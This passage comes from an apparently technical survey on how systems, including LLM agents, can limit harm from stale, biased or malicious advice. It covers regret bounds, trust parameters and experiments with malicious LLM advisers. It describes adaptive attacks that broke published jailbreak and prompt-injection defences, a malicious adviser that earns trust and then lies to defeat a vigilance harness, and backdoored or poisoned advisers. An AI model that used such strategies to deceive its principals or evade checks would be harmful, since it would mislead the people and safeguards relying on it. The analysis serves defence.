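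Anthropic calls the two layers independent because one examines what comes in and the other examines what goes out. Both could still miss the same attack, such as one that requests an action resembling ordinary work.

Anthropic's injection results don't include how often these safeguards block legitimate work. Even a low rate could disrupt long tasks. If the classifier wrongly blocked one action in 1,000, a task of 200 actions would have about an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

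Checking actions has another limit when the hijacked component only gives advice. An action classifier would not block an adviser for naming a malicious package, so the check has to come when the agent tries to install it. At that point, software can examine the package's publisher and the access it requests without knowing what was in the ticket. There is no similar check on a false entry in a customs form unless someone compares the form with another source before relying on it.

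## What changes when advice reacts to the system that follows it?

A filter that stops 99% of today's crafted tickets may stop far fewer next month if the attacker can see which ones failed. When advice adapts like this, its past error rate is a poor predictor of its future error rate.

### Errors fixed in advance and errors chosen along the way

A fixed adversary chooses every request and every error before the consumer starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses each one after seeing what the consumer has done so far. Both may know the consumer's algorithm, but neither can predict its random choices.

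A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10. Without a forecast, a skier with a fixed plan pays at least 1.9 times the optimum in the worst case, because an adversary who knows the purchase day can end the season on that day. Picking the day at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower the expected ratio to about 1.54, because a fixed adversary must set the season's length without knowing the purchase day, and no single length is bad for every purchase day. As the purchase price grows, the two ratios approach 2 and about 1.58, the general figures that Zhao and colleagues give.

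An adaptive adversary removes this advantage by waiting until the skier buys and ending the season that day. A skier who buys on day 4 pays 13 when renting would have cost 4, and one who buys on day 20 pays 29 when buying at the start would have cost 10. Whichever day the skier buys, the total is at least 1.9 times the lowest possible cost, so choosing the day at random can't bring the ratio below 1.9.

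Randomness still helps when past actions don't reveal the next one. Suppose an adversary makes exactly one of two advisers lie in each round, and the consumer flips a fair coin each time to decide which to follow. Even an adversary who has seen all the earlier flips fools the consumer only half the time on average.

Caching is more like the skier's problem, because the cache's contents reveal its past choices. With *k* slots and *k* + 1 items, an adversary who can see the contents can always request the missing item, so the cache misses every time. With the best choices in hindsight, it would miss at most about once every *k* requests. The log *k* cap in Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's bound therefore doesn't hold against this adversary.

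Occasional good predictions can limit the damage. *The Many Shapes of Advice in Online Algorithms* (2026), a Princeton thesis, considers predictions that are each correct with probability at least ε and arbitrary otherwise. When requests adapt, the best achievable ratio for a cache with *k* slots is on the order of min(*k*, 1/ε). With 1,000 slots, predictions that are right 10% of the time reduce the ratio from the order of 1,000 to the order of 10.

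### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Advice can also adapt without an adversary. Suppose a shop displays as many umbrellas as its model forecasts, and larger displays sell more, so that sales equal 10 + 0.5 × the forecast. Each week, the shop retrains the model on the latest sales. If the first forecast is 0, weekly sales are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The gap to 20 halves every week, so the forecasts settle at 20. If the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, sales are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing until stock or demand limits them.

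A forecast of 20 umbrellas is exactly right, although the shop would sell only 10 without a display. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the demand the model created.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and co-authors, gives a general condition for such loops to settle. A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data its own use produces leaves it unchanged. Let ε be the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. Let γ be a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

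$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For the shop's squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1. The factor of 0.5 is below that limit and 1.2 is above it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the conditions fails.

Some systems have no stable point. Suppose a navigation service reports a bypass as either clear (0) or congested (1), and drivers take the bypass only when it is reported clear. Each report then makes the opposite true, and repeated retraining makes the reports alternate: 1, 0, 1, 0. *Performative Prediction* includes an example with the same pattern.

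A stable point may not be the best one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes stability from performative optimality, meaning the lowest error on the data that result from using the model. Suppose larger displays also make the shop's sales more erratic, with a variance equal to the forecast *f*. The expected squared error is then (10 − 0.5*f*)² + *f*, which is 20 at the stable forecast of 20 but 19 at a forecast of 18. Retraining doesn't find 18 because it fits the latest data without accounting for how a new forecast would change them.

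Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on earlier data snapshots as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest alone. Suppose drivers avoid a road with a high forecast, so that traffic equals 10 − 1.2 × the forecast. If the model retrains on only the latest result, its forecasts swing more and more widely, for example from 4 to 5.2, 3.8, 5.5 and 3.4. If it averages the last two results, the forecasts settle near 4.5. In the shop with a factor of 1.2, averaging would only slow the growth, because there are no opposite swings to cancel out.

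A similar loop arises when a language model's outputs return as training data. Suppose an adviser names package A in 60% of its replies and the equally good package B in 40%. Engineers ask each question twice, keep the recommendation only if both replies agree, and train the next version on what they kept. A's share rises to 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, then to 84% and 96% over the next two rounds. The engineers meant to remove unreliable answers, but their filter discards a larger share of the replies naming B simply because B is less common.

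Independent data can stop this growth. The filter roughly doubles a small lead in each round. If two-thirds of the training data came from tests in which A and B did equally well, only a third of the doubled lead would remain. Each round would then reduce the lead to about two-thirds of its previous size, and A's share would return to 50%.

### Trust built and then abused

A malicious adviser can earn trust with good advice when the stakes are low, then exploit that trust when they are high. Suppose it is right in 95 rounds with a stake of 1 and wrong in five rounds with a stake of 100. The adviser is 95% accurate, but following it loses 500. If the five errors had fallen at random, the expected loss would have been about 30. A fallback that was right 80% of the time, whatever the stake, would have lost about 119.

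Weighted-majority methods let a consumer learn which advisers to trust. Each adviser has a weight, and the consumer combines their recommendations in proportion to these weights. After each round, the consumer multiplies the weight of every adviser that was wrong by a factor below 1. The methods limit *regret*, which is the consumer's total loss minus that of the best single adviser in hindsight. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, give a bound for two advisers, losses between 0 and 1, and penalties that shrink over time. After *N* rounds, regret is at most

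$$2\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}\ln 2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{8}}$$

The regret bound is about 12 after 100 rounds and 118 after 10,000, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The bound holds whatever the advisers do, even if they adapt.

The bound doesn't protect against the adviser that waits for high stakes. With losses of up to 100 per round, the bound grows a hundredfold to about 1,200, more than the 595 at stake in all rounds combined. Suppose the five large stakes come last and each error halves an adviser's weight. By then the fallback has made about 19 mistakes and the adviser none, so the adviser has more than 500,000 times the weight. The consumer therefore follows the adviser in all five rounds and loses almost 500. Scaling the penalty with the stake would limit the loss to about 100, but the consumer would then discard an honest adviser after one unlucky error at a high stake.

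Low regret also means little if every adviser is poor. A consumer can protect itself against this by including its fallback among the advisers.

### What a patient liar can gain

The same mathematics shows how much a malicious adviser gains by adapting. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) paired an honest adviser, right with probability μ, with a malicious one who knows the correct answer in every round. They proved that lying every time is nearly the best the malicious adviser can do if it has to fix its answers in advance. An adviser that always lies soon loses its influence, and the consumer's average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as from following only the honest adviser.

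Bayraktar and colleagues then let the malicious adviser choose each answer after seeing the earlier rounds. When the penalty factor is constant, this adviser can keep the average loss above 1 − μ, for example by lying when its weight is high and then telling the truth until the honest adviser makes a mistake. It cannot keep the average loss above 1 − μ² in the long run.

For example, suppose μ is 0.8, the weights start equal, and each error halves an adviser's weight. A lie that the honest adviser contradicts reduces the liar's share of the weight from 1/2 to 1/3. The honest adviser's next mistake restores it to 1/2, and the liar can lie again. The paper's formula gives an average loss of about 0.227 instead of 0.2, and an upper limit of 0.36. The liar lies in a fifth of the rounds, so both advisers are right 80% of the time, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal which one is malicious.

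If the penalties shrink over time, the long-run average loss returns to 1 − μ, but the consumer reacts slowly when a trusted adviser turns malicious. With the schedule that Bayraktar and colleagues use, a single error after 10,000 rounds lowers an adviser's weight by only about 2%. An adviser with 99% of the total weight could then lie for nearly 200 rounds in a row before its share fell to half.

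Other advisers want to gain influence rather than cause damage. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) describes a model by Roughgarden and Schrijvers in which experts choose their reports to maximise their future reputation. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents methods that have low regret and give each expert an incentive to report what it believes. Standard weighting methods don't ensure this incentive, but *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that a rule whose penalty is linear in the loss does.

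Suppose an expert believes there is a 70% chance of rain and wants to maximise its expected weight. It reports a probability *r*, and *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the consumer multiplies the weight by exp(−2(*r* − *y*)²), the expert does best by reporting about 93%, because the exponential softens the penalty for a large error. If the consumer multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.5(*r* − *y*)² instead, the best report is 70%.

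This reasoning applies to experts who look only one round ahead. For experts who plan further, Freeman and colleagues found a truthful method whose regret diminished in practice, and *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses the same problem. Methods designed for either kind of expert do not restrain a saboteur, who will accept losing influence if the damage is great enough.

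### Agents with a good or a malicious adviser

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how readily six recent language models follow a malicious adviser. The models acted as agents on three kinds of task: finding a safe game download among sites with scams and viruses, choosing the best of four online listings, and picking the one code change that safely fixed a vulnerability. The adviser, GPT-5, received the right answer and an instruction either to help the agent or to steer it away from that answer. The agents were told that the suggestions came from an external adviser, but not what its goal was.

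The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the six models. The last two columns show results with a "vigilance harness", software that separately estimates the value of the advised action.

| Task | No advice | Malicious advice | Good advice | Malicious, with harness | Good, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% | 71% | 67% |
| Code merging (10) | 67% | 41% | 98% | 63% | 83% |
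| Online shopping (10) | 68% | 22% | 92% | 67% | 72% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | 67% | 74% |

Doing well without advice didn't protect a model from malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the web tasks without advice and none with malicious advice, although its success rate in code merging fell only from 70% to 60%. The results for individual models are rough because there were so few tasks.

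The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked to assess it. On a scale from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), they rated the malicious adviser's recommended actions −0.47 on average and the good adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could judge the advice but trusted the adviser too readily. They suggest that training models to please users may be the cause, but did not test this.

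The harness makes three separate queries to a model. One extracts the recommended action from the advice, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and the third chooses an action without any advice. If the recommended and unadvised actions differ, the harness compares its trust in the adviser, λ, with an estimate of the agent's own ability, τ, and follows the higher one. After each rating *v*, it updates λ:

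$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(P - \lambda)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the adviser is helpful, which the harness calculates with Bayes' rule from λ and the rating.

If λ starts at 0.5, one piece of advice can move it no lower than 0.25 and no higher than 0.75. Shopping and code merging each involve a single decision, so in these tasks an agent with τ = 0.8 will always ignore the advice and one with τ = 0.2 will always follow it. The reported results fit this, since agents with τ = 0.2 solved none of these tasks with malicious advice and all of them with good advice.

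In the main test, τ was each model's estimated success rate without advice. The harness cut the average gain from good advice, compared with no advice, from 20 points to about 3, although Robinson and colleagues write that it largely retains the benefits of good advice. On these averages, the harness gives the highest success rate only when between about 32% and 39% of advisers are malicious. Below that range, an agent would do best to accept advice without the harness, and above it, to ignore all advice. A user who cares more about avoiding viruses than about completing tasks might still prefer the harness outside that range. A simpler remedy, a warning in the prompt that the advice may be manipulative, raised average success with malicious advice to 49% but had almost no effect in code merging.

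### Two promises that can't both hold

In some situations the consumer's opponent also learns, and can disguise whether the advice is accurate. Consider a game that the two play many times, with the consumer's payoff first in each cell and the opponent's second:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Consumer plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

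Playing up earns the consumer 1 more than playing down, whatever the opponent does. If the consumer learns to play up, the opponent learns to play left, and the consumer gets 2. If the consumer plays down slightly more than half the time, the opponent does better by playing right, and the consumer averages almost 3.5. A Stackelberg strategy is the best mix to commit to when the opponent will respond in its own interest. To find it, the consumer needs to know the opponent's payoffs, and advice can supply a prediction of them.

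*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what a consumer can guarantee when this prediction may be wrong. Ideally, a method would earn nearly the Stackelberg payoff when the prediction is accurate and have no regret when it is inaccurate. No regret means that the method's long-run average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. The paper proves that for some games no method can do both against every opponent that itself has no regret over the whole game.

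The proof relies on an opponent that responds as if it had different payoffs. The consumer follows accurate advice, sees a response that doesn't match it, and can't tell whether the advice is wrong or the opponent is bluffing. If it stops following the advice, it loses the Stackelberg payoff that accurate advice should have secured, but if it continues and the advice is wrong, it accumulates regret. The opponent can bluff for a while and still meet its no-regret condition, which applies only to the game as a whole. A bluff that lowers its payoff by 1 per round for 1,000 rounds lowers its average over a million rounds by only 0.001.

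Both promises can hold when each side has only two actions and the opponent must also have low regret within shorter periods. In the game above, the consumer could test a prediction that the opponent switches at 50% by playing down 45% of the time and then 55%. Handina and colleagues show that in some games with more actions, even against this stricter opponent, confirming the advice takes as many rounds as finding the strategy without it.

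They offer a weaker guarantee instead. The consumer tries a no-regret method for one period and the advice for another, compares the results, and commits to the better one after a further check. This earns the consumer at least as much as some outcome that two no-regret learners could have reached, though not necessarily the best such outcome. The consumer also needs to know an upper limit on the opponent's regret in each period.

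### Testing defences against attackers who know them

An attacker who knows how a defence works can search for whatever it fails to stop, so testing it with a fixed list of old attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules) and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

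The attacks tried an input, scored the result, and used the score to choose the next input. Some used automated search or a model trained to write attacks, and others came from a competition with more than 500 participants. One defence marks the trusted text in a prompt, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but a search adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, so emphasising that task didn't help.

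Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often ordinary attackers would succeed. In the public competition to hijack agents, for example, only about 3% of attempts succeeded.

The vigilance harness shows why a defence should be tested against an adviser that adapts to it. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, the malicious adviser gave bad advice from the start, and two of the three tasks involved only one decision. An adviser that knew the update rule could begin with good advice. Under the published formulas, five recommendations rated 0.9 raise λ from 0.5 to about 0.97, and a harmful action with a typical rating of −0.47 then lowers it only to 0.95. With τ = 0.7, the agent would take eight such actions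 in a row before rejecting the ninth, even though the harness had rated each one as harmful.

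## What can be guaranteed when the cause of bad advice is unknown?

An engineer often has to choose a trust rule before knowing whether the advice will be stale, biased or malicious. The vigilance harness adjusts its trust to the adviser's record, so a malicious adviser can exploit it by giving good advice until it is trusted and then lying. Other trust rules limit the damage from bad advice without relying on the adviser's record or the cause of the error.

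### Renting or buying skis

Suppose the skier from the earlier examples can again rent for 1 a day, but skis now cost *B* to buy. Zhao and colleagues describe a rule by Purohit and co-authors that lies between always following the forecast and always ignoring it. Its *trust parameter* λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is for at least *B* days, the skier buys at the start of day λ*B*. If it is for fewer, the skier waits until day *B*/λ. (Both days round up to whole numbers.)

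Suppose first that the forecast is right. In a long season, the skier rents for almost λ*B* days and then buys, which costs at most (1 + λ)*B*, compared with *B* for buying at once. In a short season, the skier only rents, which is the best choice. The consistency is therefore 1 + λ.

If the forecast wrongly predicts a long season, the worst case is a season that ends on the day the skier buys. The skier has then paid up to (1 + λ)*B* when renting throughout would have cost λ*B*, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ. If the forecast wrongly predicts a short season, the worst case is a season that lasts until the skier buys on day *B*/λ. The skier then pays up to *B*/λ + *B* when buying at the start would have cost *B*, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ. This bound is the rule's robustness.

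For *B* = 100 and λ = 1/2, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200. If the forecast is for 150 days and the season lasts 50, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, at a total cost of 149 instead of 50. The ratio is 2.98, just within the limit of 3. The table shows other settings for *B* = 100.

| λ | Purchase after a long forecast | Purchase after a short forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
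| 1 (forecast ignored) | Day 100 | Day 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | Day 25 | Day 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | Day 10 | Day 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

According to Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Wei and Zhang proved that for large *B*, no rule without randomness can improve one of these two numbers without worsening the other. Li and colleagues show that the rule can still be improved for particular forecasts. With λ = 1/2 and a forecast of 80 days, for example, the skier could buy on day 100 instead of day 200. The cost would still be the lowest possible if the forecast were correct, and the worst-case ratio would fall from 3 to 2. However, small forecast errors can become expensive. If the forecast is for 99 days and the season lasts 100, buying on day 100 leads to a total cost of 199, while the original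 rule costs only 100.

### Why the cause does not matter

The proof does not depend on where the forecast came from. With λ = 1/2, the forecast only determines whether the skier buys on day 50 or day 200, and neither choice costs more than three times the optimum, however long the season lasts. A forecast of 150 days might be last winter's figure, a ski shop's exaggeration or a number that somebody planted in a weather database, but the skier pays 149 in every case. By contrast, voting among models trained on separate shards, or among answers from separate passages, protects the consumer only if the attacker controls few of the votes.

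The cause does affect how often the worst case happens. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, build on a formula by Sun and co-authors for forecasts that are right with probability at least 1 − δ. For the skier, it limits the expected ratio to

$$(1-\delta)(1+\lambda) + \delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

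This limit is lowest at λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)), as long as δ is at most 1/2. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the best λ is 1/3 and the limit is 1.6. If it is right 50% of the time, the best λ is 1, so the skier should ignore the forecast.

Yoshinaga and Kawase also prove that the best achievable ratio is a concave function of accuracy, so each further improvement in accuracy lowers the ratio at least as much as an equal improvement before it. For the skier's rule, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% lowers the limit only from 2 to 1.98, while raising it from 90% to 100% lowers the limit from 1.6 to 1. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2026) instead compares such rules over the whole range of possible errors, because two rules can be hard to rank on consistency and robustness alone.

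### Advice that is sound only some of the time

Unlike the skier, who makes one large decision, a cache makes thousands of small ones, and good advice may be mixed with bad. Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) model this situation in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*. With each request, the consumer receives a recommended answer, such as which item to evict. The recommendation is sound and comes from a guide with probability 1 − β, and it comes from an adversary with probability β. Both know all future requests. The source is drawn independently for each request, and the consumer doesn't see which one was chosen.

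The trust rule also uses a coin. The consumer starts with an ordinary algorithm that needs no advice. For each request, it follows the recommendation with probability τ and otherwise ignores it. (A larger τ means more trust, the reverse of λ.) It also ignores any recommendation that the ordinary algorithm could never have chosen itself. For a cache with *k* slots, the ratio of misses to the optimum is at most

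$$\min\left\{\frac{2}{\tau(1-\beta)},\ \frac{2H_k}{1-\tau\beta},\ k\right\}$$

where *H*ₖ is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k*, or about 7.5 for 1,000 slots.

Dallot and colleagues prove similar bounds for two other problems. In a uniform metrical task system, the consumer is in one of *n* states, the cost of each task depends on the state, and every move between states costs 1. An example is a data centre that switches between configurations, if every switch costs the same. In online matching, a website might pair each arriving visitor with one advertiser, and each advertiser accepts only one visitor. The score for matching is the number of pairs made divided by the largest number possible, so higher is better. The table shows the guarantees for τ = 1/2, 1,000 cache slots and 1,000 states.

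| Share of recommendations that are bad | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | Advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching (lower is better) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 29.9 | 15.0 |
| Task system (lower is better) | 6.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 31.9 | 17.0 |
| Matching (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

For caching and the task system, advice improves the guarantee as long as less than about 73% of it is bad. For matching, the limit is about 39%. These limits compare worst-case bounds, so real systems may do much better. The bounds also hold over any stretch of requests, apart from a fixed allowance of 2*k* extra misses for the cache, so the consumer doesn't have to estimate β first.

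Methods designed for a single problem can do better. Zhao and colleagues describe a caching method, Guard, that matches the optimum when predictions are perfect and has a worst-case ratio of about 17 for a cache with 1,000 slots. The coin-tossing rule's main advantage is that it can be added to almost any existing algorithm.

### One coin or many

Tossing a fair coin once at the start to decide whether to follow the forecast blindly or ignore it would not protect the skier. If the forecast is for a short season and the season lasts 10,000 days, following it costs 10,000 and ignoring it costs 199. The expected cost is about 5,100, or 51 times the optimum. The ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer, even if the skier follows the forecast only 1% of the time, because the cost of following it is unbounded.

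The cache avoids this problem partly because it rejects some recommendations. Its ordinary algorithm marks each item when it is requested and may evict only unmarked items. When every item is marked and the cache needs room, it clears the marks. In the earlier example, a two-slot cache missed every request because a wrong forecast kept item A in place while requests alternated between B and C. With marking, once B or C is in the cache and marked, the cache must evict A to make room for the other. If it starts without marks, the cache misses at most twice, even when it follows every permitted recommendation.

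This restriction alone limits the ratio to *k*, or 1,000 in the example. The repeated coin tosses reduce it to 29.9, because an adversary can't know which recommendations the cache will follow. One bad eviction may lead to another, but each new toss gives the cache a chance to stop the sequence. Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that the model suits long sequences of decisions better than one-off problems such as ski rental. In ski rental, the protection comes from limiting the purchase to two days.

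### Which assumption each kind of failure strains

Stale advice can violate the assumption that errors are independent, because after the world changes, an outdated predictor may be wrong on every request until somebody retrains it. Suppose 10% of a cache's recommendations are bad, all in one stretch. The bound on the ratio is then 4.0 outside the stretch and 29.9 inside it. If the unavoidable misses occur evenly over time, the overall ratio is at most about 6.6, compared with 4.4 for independent errors. The 29.9 bound doesn't require independence, because it holds for every sequence of recommendations that an adversary fixes in advance.

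Source bias also produces correlated errors, which can make the fallback unreliable. An ordinary eviction rule has no training data, but a fallback that is another language model may have the same bias. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) cites a study of molecule design in which every language model tested underestimated the same quantity. Retrieval poisoning can also affect a fallback that searches the same store and finds the same planted page.

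A training-poisoned adviser makes it hard to choose the trust setting in advance. Suppose a forecaster has been right 99% of the time because its backdoor has never been triggered. Under the formula for the expected ratio, the best λ is then about 0.1. When the attacker finally triggers a false forecast of a long season, the skier buys on day 10. If the season ends that day, the cost is 109 instead of 10. The guarantee still holds, but it is weak because the skier chose λ based on the adviser's good record. Zhao and colleagues point out that adjusting λ over time requires a signal available before each decision and a separate proof, so it is not a simple remedy.

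An attacker who crafts a message while the system is in use can target a single irreversible action. In caching, each mistake causes one miss, and the cache can fetch the item again. Buying skis is irreversible, but it never costs more than *B*. The damage from installing a malicious package has no known maximum, so the ratio can't be bounded unless something else, such as narrow permissions, limits the damage first.

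The skier's bound holds even when errors are adaptive. The rule uses no randomness and the bound covers every combination of forecast and season, so an opponent gains nothing extra by ending the season in response to the purchase. The caching bound depends on coin tosses and assumes that the adversary fixed the bad recommendations in advance. It does not cover an adviser that chooses each recommendation after seeing what the cache evicts. Handina and colleagues proved that in some games against an opponent that also learns, no method can both benefit from accurate advice and protect against inaccurate advice.

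### When one component feeds another

Many systems pass the output of one advised component to another. The worst-case ratio of the whole system can be higher or lower than the product of the components' worst-case ratios.

Suppose two caches serve separate requests, and their ratios of actual cost to lowest possible cost are 3 and 4. Both costs add across the caches, so the overall ratio is at most 4 rather than their product, 12. Zhao and colleagues show more generally that if the system's lowest possible cost is at least a fraction *s* of the sum of the components' lowest costs, the overall ratio is at most the largest component ratio divided by *s*. If the caches often fetch the same files and joint planning could halve that sum, *s* is 1/2 and the limit rises to 8.

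Multiplying the ratios can also greatly underestimate the ratio for the whole system. Suppose a learned scheduler orders 300 jobs, of which 100 need file A, 100 need file B and 100 need file C, and a cache with two slots fetches the files in that order. The scheduler's goal is to minimise the average wait, not counting fetching time. All jobs take equally long, so every order is optimal for the scheduler. If it runs all the A jobs, then the B jobs, then the C jobs, the cache misses three times. But if slightly wrong forecasts of job length lead it to alternate A, B, C, A, B, C, even a cache with perfect foresight misses 151 times. Each component has a ratio of 1 on its own task, so the product is also 1, but the system has about 50 times as many misses as necessary.

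For a chain like this, Zhao and colleagues bound the final cost by

$$r \times d \times \mathrm{OPT}$$

where *r* is the robustness of the last component, OPT is the lowest cost possible at the start, and *d* limits how much the earlier component can raise the lowest cost possible for the later one. In the example, *d* is at least 50, and it grows with the number of jobs. It can't be calculated from either component's own guarantee. An engineer could reduce it to 1 by letting the scheduler reorder whole groups of jobs that share a file but not split them.

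The condition also requires that the last component's guarantee hold for inputs that depend on earlier events. A randomised component whose guarantee assumes fixed inputs can meet this requirement by making random choices that are independent of those events.

Smoothness carries over only if a small error in one component's output causes a limited error in the next component's input. For example, if the first output is off by at most 10, and the next step at most triples that error and adds up to 5 of its own, the total error is at most 35. When components pass free text to each other, no such multiplier limits how much an error can grow.

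### What is proved for language-model advisers

Some guarantees apply to a language model, provided that software converts its reply into the form the theorem requires. If a model forecasts the length of the ski season as a number, the limit of three times the optimum holds, because it holds for any number. The software only needs a default forecast for replies that contain no number. However, the theorem doesn't show that the model's forecasts will be right often enough to be worth using.

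Zhao and colleagues searched the literature up to 3 September 2026 and found no proof that a particular language model meets the conditions of any theorem that restricts what the advice can be. The closest case they describe is an algorithm that processes a data stream using a predictor that identifies frequent items. The theorem assumes that the predictor meets a certain standard. The experiments used ChatGPT and Gemini as predictors but don't show that either meets that standard on every stream. The search was broad but not exhaustive, so such a proof may exist.

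A language model's confidence is a poor basis for setting the trust parameter. The probability the model assigns to the words of an answer may not match the chance that the answer is correct, and agreement among repeated answers shows only that the model is consistent.

A system can instead calibrate a threshold on examples with known answers. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner called KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several actions and scores each one. The robot considers only actions that score above the threshold. If exactly one qualifies, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the user. The calibration ensures that, with a probability the user chooses, such as 85%, the right action is among those considered. That probability is an average over instructions like those in the examples, so it may be lower for unusual instructions. The guarantee may fail if the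 instructions change over time or an attacker writes them.

### Whether to ask and whether to act

None of the ratios above includes the time spent obtaining advice. Suppose a cache handles a million requests, even the best possible policy would miss 10,000 of them, and each prediction takes a hundredth as long as a miss. Asking for a prediction at every request then adds 1 to the ratio, even if every prediction is perfect.

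Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller that decides separately whether to ask a language model and whether to follow its answer. Before asking, the controller predicts the possible replies and estimates how much they would improve the result. It asks only if the estimated gain, minus a safety margin for error, is at least the price of the call. It follows the answer only if the lowest plausible value of the recommended action is within a set tolerance of the highest plausible value of any action.

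A theorem supports each test. If the safety margin covers every error in the estimates, the controller never pays for advice worth less than its price. If the ranges of plausible values are correct, the loss from following the advice is at most the tolerance. A third theorem concerns the fallback, which in this system is an agent that learns from experience. Advice changes what that agent experiences, so a guarantee for the agent alone doesn't automatically apply when it receives advice.

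The researchers tested the controller on two simple navigation tasks from BabyAI, a set of small simulated worlds. The table shows the average score with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the adviser, and the total number of calls over 60 attempts at the task.

| Policy | GoToObj: score (calls) | GoToLocal: score (calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 (0) | 0.124 (0) |
| Always ask | 0.056 (3,408) | 0.054 (3,413) |
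| Controller, practical margin | 0.122 (75) | 0.116 (59) |
| Controller, margin that the theorem covers | 0.093 (0) | 0.124 (0) |

The margin that satisfies the theorem was so large that the controller never queried the adviser. The controller was useful on GoToObj only with a much smaller margin, which the theorem does not cover. A version with a seven-billion-parameter adviser gave similar results.

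The benefit came mainly from asking rarely. In Shihab and colleagues' tests, the controller did clearly better than a schedule with the same number of randomly timed calls in only one of four comparisons, and it never did clearly better than a schedule that made all its calls early. The test for following advice was also imperfect, since the controller followed about 47% of the replies the researchers had corrupted and 65% of the correct ones. The study is small, with weak advisers and simple tasks, so a better-calibrated margin might narrow the gap between the theory and the working system.

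### Checks that do not depend on the adviser

Samani and Atkeson list six ways in which a system can change its reliance on a language model:

- assign the task to another source
- give the model's contribution less weight
- ask the model less often
- check its output more often
- stop using an earlier contribution
- narrow its choices

Each guarantee requires something else in the system, such as another source, a reliable check or a way to continue without the model. The reviewed studies suggest that adjusting reliance on advice to its past performance can improve results in particular systems, but they don't guarantee improvement in all systems.

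The strength of a guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the check. Samani and Atkeson cite a 2023 study by Valmeekam and co-authors in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. When GPT-4 judged 100 such plans, it rejected one of the 55 valid ones and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so as a check it would have stopped only seven bad plans. A conventional program that compares each plan with the rules and the goal stops all 45, and it would do so whether the planner's errors came from old data, a biased source or an attacker. But it guarantees only that a plan satisfies the rules and goal written into it, so it would still approve a plan that breaks a requirement they leave out.

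## How can one tell which failure has occurred, and what if there are several?

A limit on the damage can hold regardless of what went wrong, but a repair has to match the cause. An engineer can look for the cause by asking the same question again with one thing changed. If the bad recommendation disappears, the thing that changed probably contributed to it.

### Seven reruns

The reruns below follow from the definitions of the six kinds, not from a published protocol. Each rerun makes the named change and keeps everything else as it was during the incident.

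| Rerun | A changed answer points to | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Harmful advice of any kind | Ordinary variation; sound advice that the consumer misapplied |
| Same evidence, with its validity date stated | Stale | A false page, because a model may distrust any page marked as expired |
| Another source (a different company's model, same store and input) | Source-biased | Poisoned or outdated weights in the first model |
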